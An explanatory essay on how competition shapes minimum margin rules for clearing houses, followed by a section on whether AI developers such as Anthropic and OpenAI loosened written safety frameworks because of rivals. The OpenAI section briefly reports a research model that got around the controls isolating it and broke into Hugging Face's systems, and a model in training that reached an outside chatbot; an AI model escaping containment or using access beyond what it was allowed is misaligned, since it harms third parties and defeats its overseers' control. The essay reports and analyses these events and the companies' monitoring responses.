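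Eurex Clearing thought two days was an adequate minimum and warned that members might move their own positions into "client" accounts to get the lower margin. The final rule excludes the proprietary positions of companies in the member's group, which blocks the most obvious way to do this.

The change was therefore not simply a cut for accounts in which many clients' positions used to cancel out. Most respondents to ESMA's consultation confirmed that clearing houses would usually hold more margin, though some of these respondents were clients who stood to pay less. But the EU also allowed the one-day period for accounts that hold a single client's positions. These accounts never benefited from netting between clients, so their minimum fell by 29% with no offsetting increase. ESMA argued that a separate account protects the client better and that closing such positions in one day would add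 only limited difficulty.

ESMA cited the competitive threat from US clearing houses as a reason for the EU's decision. But US clearing houses accepted the two-day period for their members' own positions, so each side adopted part of the other's standard rather than both settling on the weaker rule.

### Swaps turn into futures

In October 2012, the exchange company ICE turned some 800 energy swaps into futures over a weekend. Its rival CME began letting customers trade some 500 cleared energy swaps as futures on the same day, according to Osipovich's *Futurisation worries end-users of OTC energy derivatives*. The CFTC's rules required enough margin to cover five days of price moves for many swaps but only one day for futures, so the switch looks like a way to avoid the higher minimum.

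But the minimum for energy swaps was also one day. Rennison reports in *Brokers lift the lid on swaps-to-futures confusion at Ice* that traders faced exactly the same margin requirements after the switch. ICE (2012) said that its customers wanted the regulatory certainty of futures. New rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, threatened to make swaps more costly, and companies that traded them risked having to register as dealers. Margin was not the reason for the energy switch, but the switch still shows how quickly an exchange can relabel hundreds of contracts to avoid a set of rules.

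Interest rate and credit default swaps did have a higher margin floor than futures. The floor was five days for swaps and one day for futures, and by the square-root rule a five-day margin is about 2.24 times a one-day margin. Exchanges began to offer "swap futures", which imitate the payments of a swap. CME advertised that its version combined the economic exposure of a swap with "the margin and liquidity benefits of a futures contract". In a letter to the CFTC, Barnard (2013) took this advertising as proof that regulatory arbitrage was the main motive for swap futures.

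The financial data company Bloomberg ran a swap trading platform and feared that its customers would leave for the exchanges. It asked the CFTC to reduce the five-day minimum and sued in April 2013. Bloomberg argued that if a swap and a future carried the same risk, either the swap had too much margin or the future had too little.

Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the case in June for lack of standing because Bloomberg had not shown that the rule would harm it. She explained in *Bloomberg L.P. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2013) that the rule only set minimums, so clearing houses could still use five days for swap futures. Bloomberg's lawyers conceded that they had no evidence of a clearing house using fewer. The judge also noted that the race to the bottom the CFTC wanted to prevent was not happening at the time. She did not have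 to decide whether the difference between swaps and futures was justified.

Trade press accounts support Bloomberg's fears more than its lawyers did. Risk.net's *OTC Derivatives Clearing Summit* reports that the swap futures of CME and Eris, a smaller exchange, used a liquidation period of no more than about two days. The head of fixed income derivatives at the fund manager Vanguard also told Markets Media that newer swap futures had a two-day margin requirement. By the square-root rule, a two-day period requires 37% less margin than a five-day period for swaps.

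A lower margin on futures than on swaps could still be right. Kim Taylor, who ran CME's clearing house, told a CFTC meeting that the clearing house generally had several ways to close a defaulter's futures but could close swaps only by auction. A future and a swap that make the same payments can therefore take different amounts of time to sell after a default. This argument is weaker for the most heavily traded swaps, which Bloomberg said clearing houses could often sell in less than a day.

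The lower margin attracted little business. Clarus' *Swap Futures 2016 Progress* counted a little over $20 billion of open positions in swap futures, compared with $27 trillion in ordinary dollar interest rate swaps at CME and its rival LCH. Even in its best weeks, trading in swap futures was about 1% of trading in those swaps. Market participants blamed a lack of support from dealers, the limits of futures trading and improvements in cleared swaps, according to Risk.net's *Futurisation facing headwinds as cleared swaps evolve*. The five-day floor held partly because most traders had other reasons to keep using swaps, much as many traders stayed in Osaka when Singapore asked for far less margin.

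### Who benefits from equal margins

Companies that lose business to a rival with lower margins have an obvious reason to call for equal ones. In 1991, an economist at the Chicago Fed made this objection to some critics who wanted to raise the margin on stock index futures to the 50% that applied to shares. The critics said that low margins on futures made share prices more volatile, but he found no evidence that higher margins reduced later volatility. Instead, exchanges raised margins after volatility had increased.

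He suspected that the stock exchanges wanted to protect their most profitable customers. Small investors made less than 15% of trades by volume but paid the highest markups. Many were moving their savings into pension funds and other institutions, which used futures to manage risk cheaply. More expensive futures would make these institutions less attractive to small investors. He predicted that the attempt would fail because the institutions would move their trading off the exchanges or abroad.

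An argument for matching the margins on two products should be judged by whether they carry the same risk, even when the company making it stands to gain. Margin on shares is a down payment and futures margin is not, so the same percentage would not make them equally safe, and the objection to matching them succeeds. The objection is weaker for security futures and options, because traders can build nearly the same position from options, although Cboe and MIAX had a commercial interest in keeping futures margin at 20%. The Japanese officials who urged Singapore to tighten its rules in the 1990s had a poor case by this test, because Osaka had not based its 30% margin on an estimate of risk.

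A shared floor can also preserve an inefficient way of calculating margin. *Regulatory Competition and the Efficiency of Alternative Derivative Product Margining Systems* (Kupiec and White, 1996) compared two methods using options on US stock index futures. One set fixed charges for listed combinations of positions, and the other calculated the largest loss on the whole portfolio. The portfolio method covered one-day losses almost as well as the fixed charges, with much less collateral. The paper suggests that competition between regulatory systems helps remove such unnecessary costs. Some of the margin that competition removes may therefore have added little safety.

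Unequal margin minimums can also protect incumbents. O'Malia worried about a CFTC proposal that would have forced exchanges to delist any future that did less than 85% of its trading on the central market. New contracts often trade mainly outside that market at first. If an exchange relisted such a contract as a financial swap, the swap would have needed enough margin to cover five days of price moves, while an established rival's identical future needed enough for one. The CFTC had not adopted that part of the proposal by mid-2013.

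### What keeps a floor in place

A margin floor has to cover every product that traders would accept as a substitute. The CFTC proposed a five-day period for swaps traded away from futures exchanges and one day for the same swaps traded on them. It dropped the distinction after companies objected, but kept separate rules for swaps and futures. Simple categories are easy to apply, but traders can easily avoid them by renaming the contract. EU rules are more flexible and let a clearing house use a shorter period for an over-the-counter derivative with the same risk characteristics as an exchange-traded one, if it can convince its supervisor. This prevents arbitrary differences but relies on the supervisor's judgement, and case-by-case decisions can be slow. O'Malia reports that the CFTC took about two years to approve a one-day period instead of two for some contracts on a Dubai exchange.

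Regulators also need a common measure. Someone who compared only the number of days that margin must cover would have concluded that European clearing houses always held more margin for clients than American ones, when the opposite was often true. Comparing margins and breaches on the same test portfolios would be more informative. In 2016, the CFTC and the European Commission asked whether the international principles on margin were detailed enough.

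When business can move abroad, a minimum margin rule also depends on agreement between governments, which need a reason to agree. The EU could withhold recognition that US clearing houses wanted, and the US could point to European clearing houses that wanted easier access to American customers. Japan apparently had nothing comparable to offer Singapore, whose exchange depended heavily on Nikkei futures. Even the 2016 agreement between the EU and the US bound only those two jurisdictions. Both sides said they would watch whether lighter rules elsewhere gave clearing houses there an advantage, and the European Commission reserved the right to act if countries it had already recognised made competition uneven.

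## Can rules stop margins from thinning in calm times?

Most margin floors fix the confidence level and the number of days but leave clearing houses to estimate volatility. The estimate falls when markets stay quiet, and the margin falls with it, without anyone deciding to cut it. When volatility returns, margin jumps, and traders have to find cash just when it is hardest to get. Regulators call this pattern procyclicality, and the EU has had rules against it since 2013.

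### How a quiet year lowers the margin

Suppose a clearing house estimates volatility from the last 250 trading days, weighting each day equally. Daily volatility was 1% on 230 of those days and 4% on the 20 days of a crisis. Averaging the variances gives an estimate of √((230 × 1² + 20 × 4²) / 250), or about 1.48%. The one-day margin at 99% confidence on a contract worth 100,000 is then about 3,450. After a calm year, the 20 crisis days drop out of the data and the estimate falls to 1%. The margin falls by about a third, to 2,330, even though the clearing house has not changed any settings.

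The next crisis then starts with margins at this low level. Members receive large margin calls at the same time, and some sell assets to raise the cash. Their sales move prices further, which raises the volatility estimate again. The Bank of England's *Draft supervisory statement on CCP margin* (2025) gives the example of March 2020, when large margin increases left some market participants needing far more cash than they had expected. This may have worsened the cash shortage.

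A cautious clearing house could keep the margin at 3,450 after the crisis days have dropped out. But its customers would then have to post 48% more than at a rival that followed the formula, perhaps for years. Much of the benefit would go to others, because fewer forced sales help everyone in the market, including the rival's members. If the clearing house instead waited until the next crisis to raise margins, it would lose little business to rivals, because they would all have to raise theirs at about the same time.

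CME did not lower its margins immediately when volatility fell, which suggests that this pressure has limits. Abruzzo and Park conclude that procyclicality at CME is a bigger concern in recessions than in expansions.

### The EU's three tools

EU law requires each clearing house to use at least one of three tools. As Better Regulation's *Article 28 Procyclicality* (2013) sets them out, a clearing house can:

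- add a buffer of at least 25% to its calculated margins, which it allows to be "temporarily exhausted" when those margins are rising significantly;
- give at least 25% weight to "stressed observations", meaning price moves from turbulent periods;
- keep its margins at or above the level it would calculate from ten years of volatility.

The contract from the first section, with its one-day margin of about 2,800, shows how the tools work. Suppose that its margin would be 8,400 if calculated with volatility from stressed periods and 4,000 with volatility from the past ten years, and that volatility then doubles.

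| Tool | Margin before | Margin after | Extra cash needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 5,600 | 2,800 | 100% |
| 25% buffer, fully released | 3,500 | 5,600 | 2,100 | 60% |
| 25% weight on stress | 4,200 | 6,300 | 2,100 | 50% |
| Ten-year floor | 4,000 | 5,600 | 1,600 | 40% |

The stress-weighted margin is three quarters of the ordinary margin plus a quarter of 8,400. In calm times that is 2,100 plus 2,100, or 4,200. The excess over the ordinary margin shrinks automatically as the ordinary margin rises, from 1,400 to 700 in this example, reaching zero when the ordinary margin is 8,400.

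All three tools reduce the jump by collecting more margin beforehand. The floor reduces it most in this example, but it has no effect once the ordinary margin is above it. If the ordinary margin were already 4,000 when volatility doubled, the margin would rise by 100% with the floor, 60% with the buffer and 59% with the stress weight. If volatility tripled from the original calm level, the stress weight would do best, with a rise of 100%, compared with 110% with the floor, 140% with the buffer and 200% without any tool.

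The buffer also works only if the clearing house releases it. If it keeps adding 25%, the margin still doubles, from 3,500 to 7,000, and traders need 3,500 in extra cash, more than the 2,800 they would need without a buffer.

The tools only partly limit a clearing house's freedom to set margins, because they build on whatever margin its own model calculates. If less cautious settings lowered the calculated margin by a quarter, from 2,800 to 2,100, adding a 25% buffer would bring it to 2,625. The clearing house would comply with the procyclicality rule yet collect less than the 2,800 it collected before without a buffer, and back-testing would be slow to reveal the cut.

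### The tools in 2020 and 2022

No EU clearing house triggered default procedures or used money from the waterfall during the crash of March and April 2020, according to ESMA's *Review of the RTS with respect to the procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023). Grothe and colleagues found that margin breaches did not become significantly more or less frequent around the start of the pandemic. The margins therefore served their main purpose, which is to cover losses.

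They did less well at staying stable, since the same data include a rise of nearly 20% that market conditions did not explain. Margins often rose more where the EU's rules did not apply, including by 150% on Nikkei futures in Japan. That comparison does not show how much the tools helped, because the contracts and margin models also differed. There was no comparison group within the EU, because every clearing house there had to use at least one tool. Grothe and colleagues also point out that stable breaches could mean that the higher margins matched the higher risk, in which case some of the increase was necessary.

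Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test, particularly in energy. Prices and volatility rose together, which ESMA describes as apparently the worst case for procyclicality. Many clearing houses measure price moves in percentages, so a contract's margin doubles when its price doubles, even if volatility stays the same. If volatility doubles too, the margin quadruples, from 2,800 to 11,200 in the example. A 25% buffer reduces this increase from 300% to 220%. Measuring price moves in euros or dollars instead would stop margin from rising automatically with the price, but ESMA found that neither method is better for all products.

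ESMA reports that some margin increases in 2022 were too large for a 25% buffer to absorb. The buffer could run out early and leave nothing to soften later increases. Energy companies and commodity traders had particular trouble because they cannot borrow cash as quickly as banks can.

Nickel moved even more sharply on 8 March 2022, when its price on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, to over $100,000 a tonne, and the exchange suspended trading and cancelled that day's trades. If a margin is set as a percentage of the price, a doubling of the price would double the margin even if the percentage stayed the same. A 25% buffer would reduce that increase only from 100% to 60%. The buffer also would not reduce variation margin, which traders who had bet on a fall owed because the price rose.

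The rules did not prevent sudden increases in 2026 either. EEX's clearing house is subject to them, yet it made its 105% increase during the war with Iran. ESMA had warned that no tool can absorb every jump if the underlying margin model reacts too strongly. A clearing house that updates its margin rates infrequently can also pass several weeks of rising volatility on to traders in a single increase.

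### What ESMA wanted to change

The 2013 rule gives clearing houses wide discretion in applying the tools, and ESMA found that practice varied widely. The stress weight is the vaguest tool. The rule does not define a stressed observation, explain how to include it in the margin, or give a period in which to look for one. It refers instead to an article about liquidation periods, which does not answer these questions. One clearing house could choose the worst days of 2008 and get a stress margin of 8,400, while another could choose a mildly turbulent month and get 3,600. In the example, the first would ask for a margin of 4,200 in calm times and the second would ask for 3,000.

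The ten-year floor is more precise but can be too low. It tends to reflect average volatility over the ten years, and a bad period drops out once it is more than ten years old. By March 2020, a ten-year look-back no longer included the 2008 crisis. A longer look-back would include it, but would also add many more ordinary days, which would dilute its effect.

To compare possible changes, ESMA simulated the tools on 12 simple portfolios, one betting on a rise and one betting on a fall in each of six asset classes. It measured the largest margin increases over three days, the worst shortfalls and the highest margins. A buffer above 25% reduced shortfalls but raised average and peak margins, and the added benefit shrank when the buffer was very large. ESMA used hindsight to choose when to release the buffer in the simulation, so these results show the best case.

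ESMA kept all three tools and proposed closer rules for each of them:

- A clearing house using the buffer would have to justify its size, consider a minimum margin as well, and write down when it would release and rebuild the buffer.
- The stress margin would have to come from the same model as the ordinary margin, with data from highly volatile periods.
- The ten-year floor would have to include extreme price moves from earlier periods if the ten years did not contain enough of them.

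ESMA also wanted to ban scaling for the stress weight and the floor. In a calm market, scaling shrinks price moves from past crises to match current conditions, which can undo much of the tool's effect. If scaling reduced the stress margin in the example from 8,400 to 4,000, the calm margin would be 3,100 instead of 4,200. Most of the clearing houses that responded opposed the ban.

They also objected to putting extreme historical scenarios into initial margin. They argued that the default fund exists to cover losses in such scenarios, and that covering them through margin would change the balance between what each member pays for itself and what members share. In response, ESMA gave clearing houses more freedom to choose the scenarios. It did not accept the complaint that margins would exceed the legal confidence level in calm times as well as in a crisis, because the tool is meant to keep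 margins above that level in calm times.

A simpler rule would cap margin increases. ESMA rejected this, and almost all respondents agreed. Under a legal cap of 50%, a clearing house with a margin of 2,800 could raise it only to 4,200 when volatility doubled, although it needed 5,600. The 1,400 shortfall would expose its other members to a larger loss if a member defaulted.

### Choosing the mildest tool

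A clearing house worried about its rivals has a reason to choose the tool that adds least to margins in calm times. In the example, this is the buffer, which adds 700, against 1,200 for the floor and 1,400 for the stress weight. The buffer also dampens the jump least. ESMA reports that the buffer is one of the most widely used tools. This fits the concern but does not confirm it, because the buffer is also easy to apply, and clearing houses often use it when a product has too little price history for the other two.

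ESMA's draft required each clearing house to explain why its choice of tool suited its products, members and risk management, but not to compare the three tools, which ESMA thought too burdensome. This seems a weak check, because a clearing house that wanted the cheapest tool could probably find a respectable reason for it, and without a comparison its supervisor might not see what the other tools would have done. A stronger part of the draft would have made clearing houses demonstrate every year how well their whole margin model limited procyclicality, with the supervisor checking the result.

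The timing of a release is harder to regulate. Clearing houses wanted discretion, while their members and clients wanted limits on it and more information about how clearing houses would use it. ESMA found no release strategy that worked best for every product and crisis. It therefore proposed that clearing houses set thresholds in advance but remain free to depart from them under agreed procedures. That is reasonable, but traders cannot count on the release. A clearing house that fears a default has a reason to keep the extra collateral, and a release can also come too early, leaving nothing to release later in the crisis.

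The tools also cost traders money in calm years. If a trader pays 3% a year to fund collateral, the extra 700 to 1,400 in the example costs 21 to 42 a year on a contract worth 100,000. In return, the trader needs 700 to 1,200 less new cash when volatility doubles. This may be a poor bargain for a bank but a good one for an energy company that would otherwise have to sell assets in a falling market. A common minimum at least prevents one EU clearing house from avoiding the cost entirely while its EU rivals bear it. It does less to limit competition from abroad, though the 2016 agreement made measures against procyclicality a condition of EU recognition for US clearing houses.

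### Where the rules stand in 2026

ESMA sent its draft to the European Commission in July 2023, and the Commission had three months to decide whether to endorse it. It appears not to have adopted the draft, since Article 28 still had its 2013 wording in November 2025. Risk.net's *EU clearing houses want global standard on procyclicality* reports that other regulatory discussions had delayed the new rules, and that clearing houses wanted a much less prescriptive approach from the EU. The Commission has not openly shelved the revision. In October 2025 it postponed 115 pieces of detailed financial legislation until at least October 2027, but the procyclicality rules are not on the list in CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*.

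International bodies have concentrated on making margins easier to predict. In January 2025, the global committees of banking, payments and securities regulators (BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO) published ten proposals for clearing houses and their members in *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025). The proposals cover disclosure, how clearing houses measure responsiveness (how strongly margin reacts to market volatility), and how they control manual overrides of their models. ESMA's *Final Report on the Draft RTS on Margin Transparency requirements* (2026) drafts detailed EU rules on disclosure. The committees' proposals were not binding law, and the law firm A&O Shearman noted when they were published that the committees still had to consider how to implement them.

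The derivatives association ISDA (2022) had already argued that the EU's tools need transparency and good governance to be effective. Transparency can help traders predict margin calls and set cash aside for them, even if the calls are no smaller. But better forecasts do not make a clearing house collect more in calm times, so they do little to stop competition from thinning margins.

The UK plans to keep the three tools and add a test of the results. Under the Bank of England's draft, each clearing house would set the largest margin change it expects over a given period and would have to review its model if the actual change were larger, though this threshold is not a cap. The review would weigh the trade-offs between how well margin covers losses, how much it costs on average and how sharply it reacts to volatility. For example, a clearing house could make its margin steadier by letting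 it cover fewer losses, so a regulator that looked only at stability might reward a thinner margin. The Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) scheduled the final rules for mid-2026 at the earliest, with most of them taking effect six months after publication.

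## Have AI developers loosened their written safety rules because of rivals?

Regulators set minimum standards for clearing houses, but AI developers mostly write their own, in safety frameworks they can revise when they like. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and named competition as one of the reasons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model with less protection. Both companies have also loosened some rules for stated reasons other than competition, and have tightened some rules.

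### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Once a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic needed stronger protections against misuse and theft. If these were not ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

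Anthropic therefore had to notice a dangerous capability before a model fully acquired it, although it could test only from time to time. The 2023 policy addressed this with a numerical buffer, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The buffer was measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. A model trained with twice the computing power by a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic would test at least each time effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed the tests and one that was dangerous.

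If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, a sixfold buffer means that tests should start to show warning signs at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below 100, finds no warning signs and continues training. It tests again just below 400 and finds them while the model is still about 200 units short of becoming dangerous. With a threefold buffer, warning signs starting at 100 would mean danger at 300, which the model could pass before the second test. The buffer allowed for progress between tests, much as initial margin allows for price moves during the liquidation period.

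Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.0, in October 2024. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from the dangerous level and give informal estimates of how further training would change the results. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended a second trigger, for improvements made to a model after its main training, from three months to six.

The old buffer might not have covered the new interval. If such improvements doubled effective compute every six months, a model could advance by a factor of 5.7 (4 × 1.41) between tests under the three-month rule and by a factor of 8 under the six-month rule.

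Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be, and that the three-month cycle had forced its teams to test often instead of well. Its review of its first year under the policy partly supports this. Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest tests were three days late, that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. By publishing that figure, Anthropic had therefore promised more caution than it could show it was exercising.

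Neither explanation mentions rivals. A less precise rule is cheaper to comply with, so commercial pressure could have made the change more attractive. But the same revision added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, which a company that only wanted lighter obligations would have had little reason to add.

Another change came in May 2025, when Anthropic lowered a security requirement just as it had to meet it. That month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk, because misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of people getting round the model's filters.

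### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 (February 2026) was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is largest for models that could automate AI research. Under the industry recommendation, a developer should argue convincingly that its models would not make even teams backed by the most powerful states much more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, central records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The company says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. It now publishes its detailed goals in a "roadmap" and describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments".

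Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for changing its policy. Its tests had become ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could not argue strongly that they were safe but did not prove that they were dangerous. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models existed by the time it finished. Anthropic also says that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards the old policy envisaged. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

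By its own account, Anthropic loosened this rule partly because of rivals. It gives competition the most weight in the policy itself, where it argues that if one developer paused and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic loosened the rule in advance, since it also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

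Some commitments to delay remain, and they depend on where rivals stand.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival at the frontier has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
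| A close rival has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The first two rows apply only to models that could double the pace of AI progress. The first resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader can be as careful as its lead allows. The second is a form of reciprocity, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. If there were four rivals and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for each, it would get it for all four only 41% of the time. Racing is most likely in the situation described in the last row, where the policy relies on Anthropic's discretion. Version 3.1 (April 2026) makes explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

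Anthropic did add a rule for cases where it goes ahead with a risky model mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway. It must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve.

Critics replied that a promise was never worth much if a company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the change a breach of Anthropic's commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race itself. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that they could have avoided it by pushing to turn their voluntary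 commitments into law.

In July 2024 the policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who fund expensive training runs would not tolerate rules that cut into returns. Gallagher quotes them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, alongside a more sympathetic explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky says the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since the alternative was a ruinous pause. He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

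Karnofsky has an interest in defending the change, but he identifies a real weakness of strict rules that a company enforces itself. A developer that must stop at a threshold can avoid stopping by interpreting its tests generously, and outsiders would see only that it had complied. Dropping the threshold removes that temptation, but also the main commitment to which outsiders could hold the company.

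### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to such harm much easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new route, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place while still developing it.

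A section on "marginal risk" allows an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, and it may lower the requirements only if it:

- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

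OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of this clause by early December 2026. Using it requires an announcement, so the apparent lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used it.

A careless release by a rival could also influence an ordinary decision at OpenAI without anyone invoking the marginal risk clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other companies apply. At this step, OpenAI doesn't have to announce a lower standard or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

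The 2025 rewrite loosened other rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because persuasion did not meet the new criteria, and moved it to other policies. It also dropped the "Low" and "Medium" risk levels, which it said did not affect its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the lower levels had helped people compare models on a common scale.

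For Critical capabilities, the rewritten Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Another LessWrong analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that when OpenAI published this requirement, it had no model with such capabilities and had not worked out what the safeguards would be.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

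Two events in the summer of 2026 forced OpenAI to work it out. In July, one of its research models got around the controls meant to isolate it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time OpenAI had given it to any model.

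OpenAI responded by tightening its practices. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, a hold on its largest planned run, and stronger isolation of research systems from the internet. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused, and some continued under the strictest controls. OpenAI said that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot.

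OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing certain training runs.

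In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Once staff use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's own code, so the company relies more on behavioural tests and filters.

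OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. If the April 2025 text still applies, the company can lower its requirements because of a rival, even though its practice has become stricter.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it attached no list of conditions. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions.

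In Meta's framework from the same month, the highest risk level depends on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Taken literally, this test could keep a Meta model below that level if a rival had an equally capable one, because neither would uniquely enable the attack.

Under the best-known rule in xAI's framework of August 2025, as Gallagher describes it, xAI may not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This limit does not change when a rival becomes less careful, but xAI still decides which models it covers, and soon decided that it did not cover a coding model.

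### Sorting the changes

The table sorts the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI by the reasons that the companies themselves gave.

| | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looser because of rivals | OpenAI, 2025: may lower safeguards after a rival's unsafe release | A rival's release would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve |
| | Anthropic, 2026: no unilateral promise to pause | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front; also ambiguous tests and little regulation |
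| Looser for other reasons | Anthropic, 2024: no sixfold buffer, longer test interval | Immature science, rushed tests |
| | Anthropic, 2025: fewer insiders to guard against | Little effect on the main risks |
| | OpenAI, 2025: no tracking of persuasion | Outside the definition of severe risk |
| Stricter | Anthropic, 2024: new threshold for AI research | Possible rapid, unpredictable advances |
| | Anthropic, April 2026: trust may request outside review of risk reports | Part of a wider role for the trust in oversight |
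| | OpenAI, 2026: stronger isolation and monitoring | Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |

The promise to pause mattered more than most of the other rules together, so counting the rows would be misleading. The companies' stated reasons may also be incomplete. A company that blames competition for a weaker rule is credible because it has little to gain from saying so, but competition may still have played a part when a company blames immature science.

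Rivalry has also raised some standards. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Footnotes in OpenAI's 2025 text compare its safety reports to Anthropic's and credit Meta with some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track, which suggests that companies learn from one another. But they mostly copied documents and procedures, which cost far less than a pause.

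### Should one company's safeguards depend on another's?

Anthropic and its critics both fear that the least careful developer will set the standard. Anthropic thinks this would happen if careful companies stopped development, and its critics think it will happen if careful companies lower their requirements to keep up.

Suppose Anthropic's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a rival's have a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is 11.8%. If Anthropic stops, the rival's 10% risk remains. If Anthropic continues and its research or example cuts the rival's risk to 8%, the combined chance is 9.8%, slightly lower than if it had stopped. The case for continuing therefore depends on having that much influence on rivals. This influence is very hard to measure, and a company that wants to continue has a strong incentive to overestimate it.

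Every developer can reason the same way. If five developers each pose a 2% risk, the combined risk is 9.6%. Any one of them could relax its safeguards until its own risk doubled, and the combined risk would rise by less than two percentage points. If all five did so, it would rise to 18.5%.

How far a rival's carelessness excuses a company also depends on the danger. For deliberate misuse, the excuse can be reasonable. Suppose 100 would-be attackers have access to both OpenAI's model and a rival's, and 50 of them can get past the rival's safeguards. If the 10 who can get past OpenAI's stricter safeguards are among those 50, then 50 attackers succeed in total, and the total would be the same if OpenAI let through 40 of the 50. But if success on one model is independent of success on the other, an average of 55 attackers succeed when OpenAI lets through 10, and 70 when it lets through 40.

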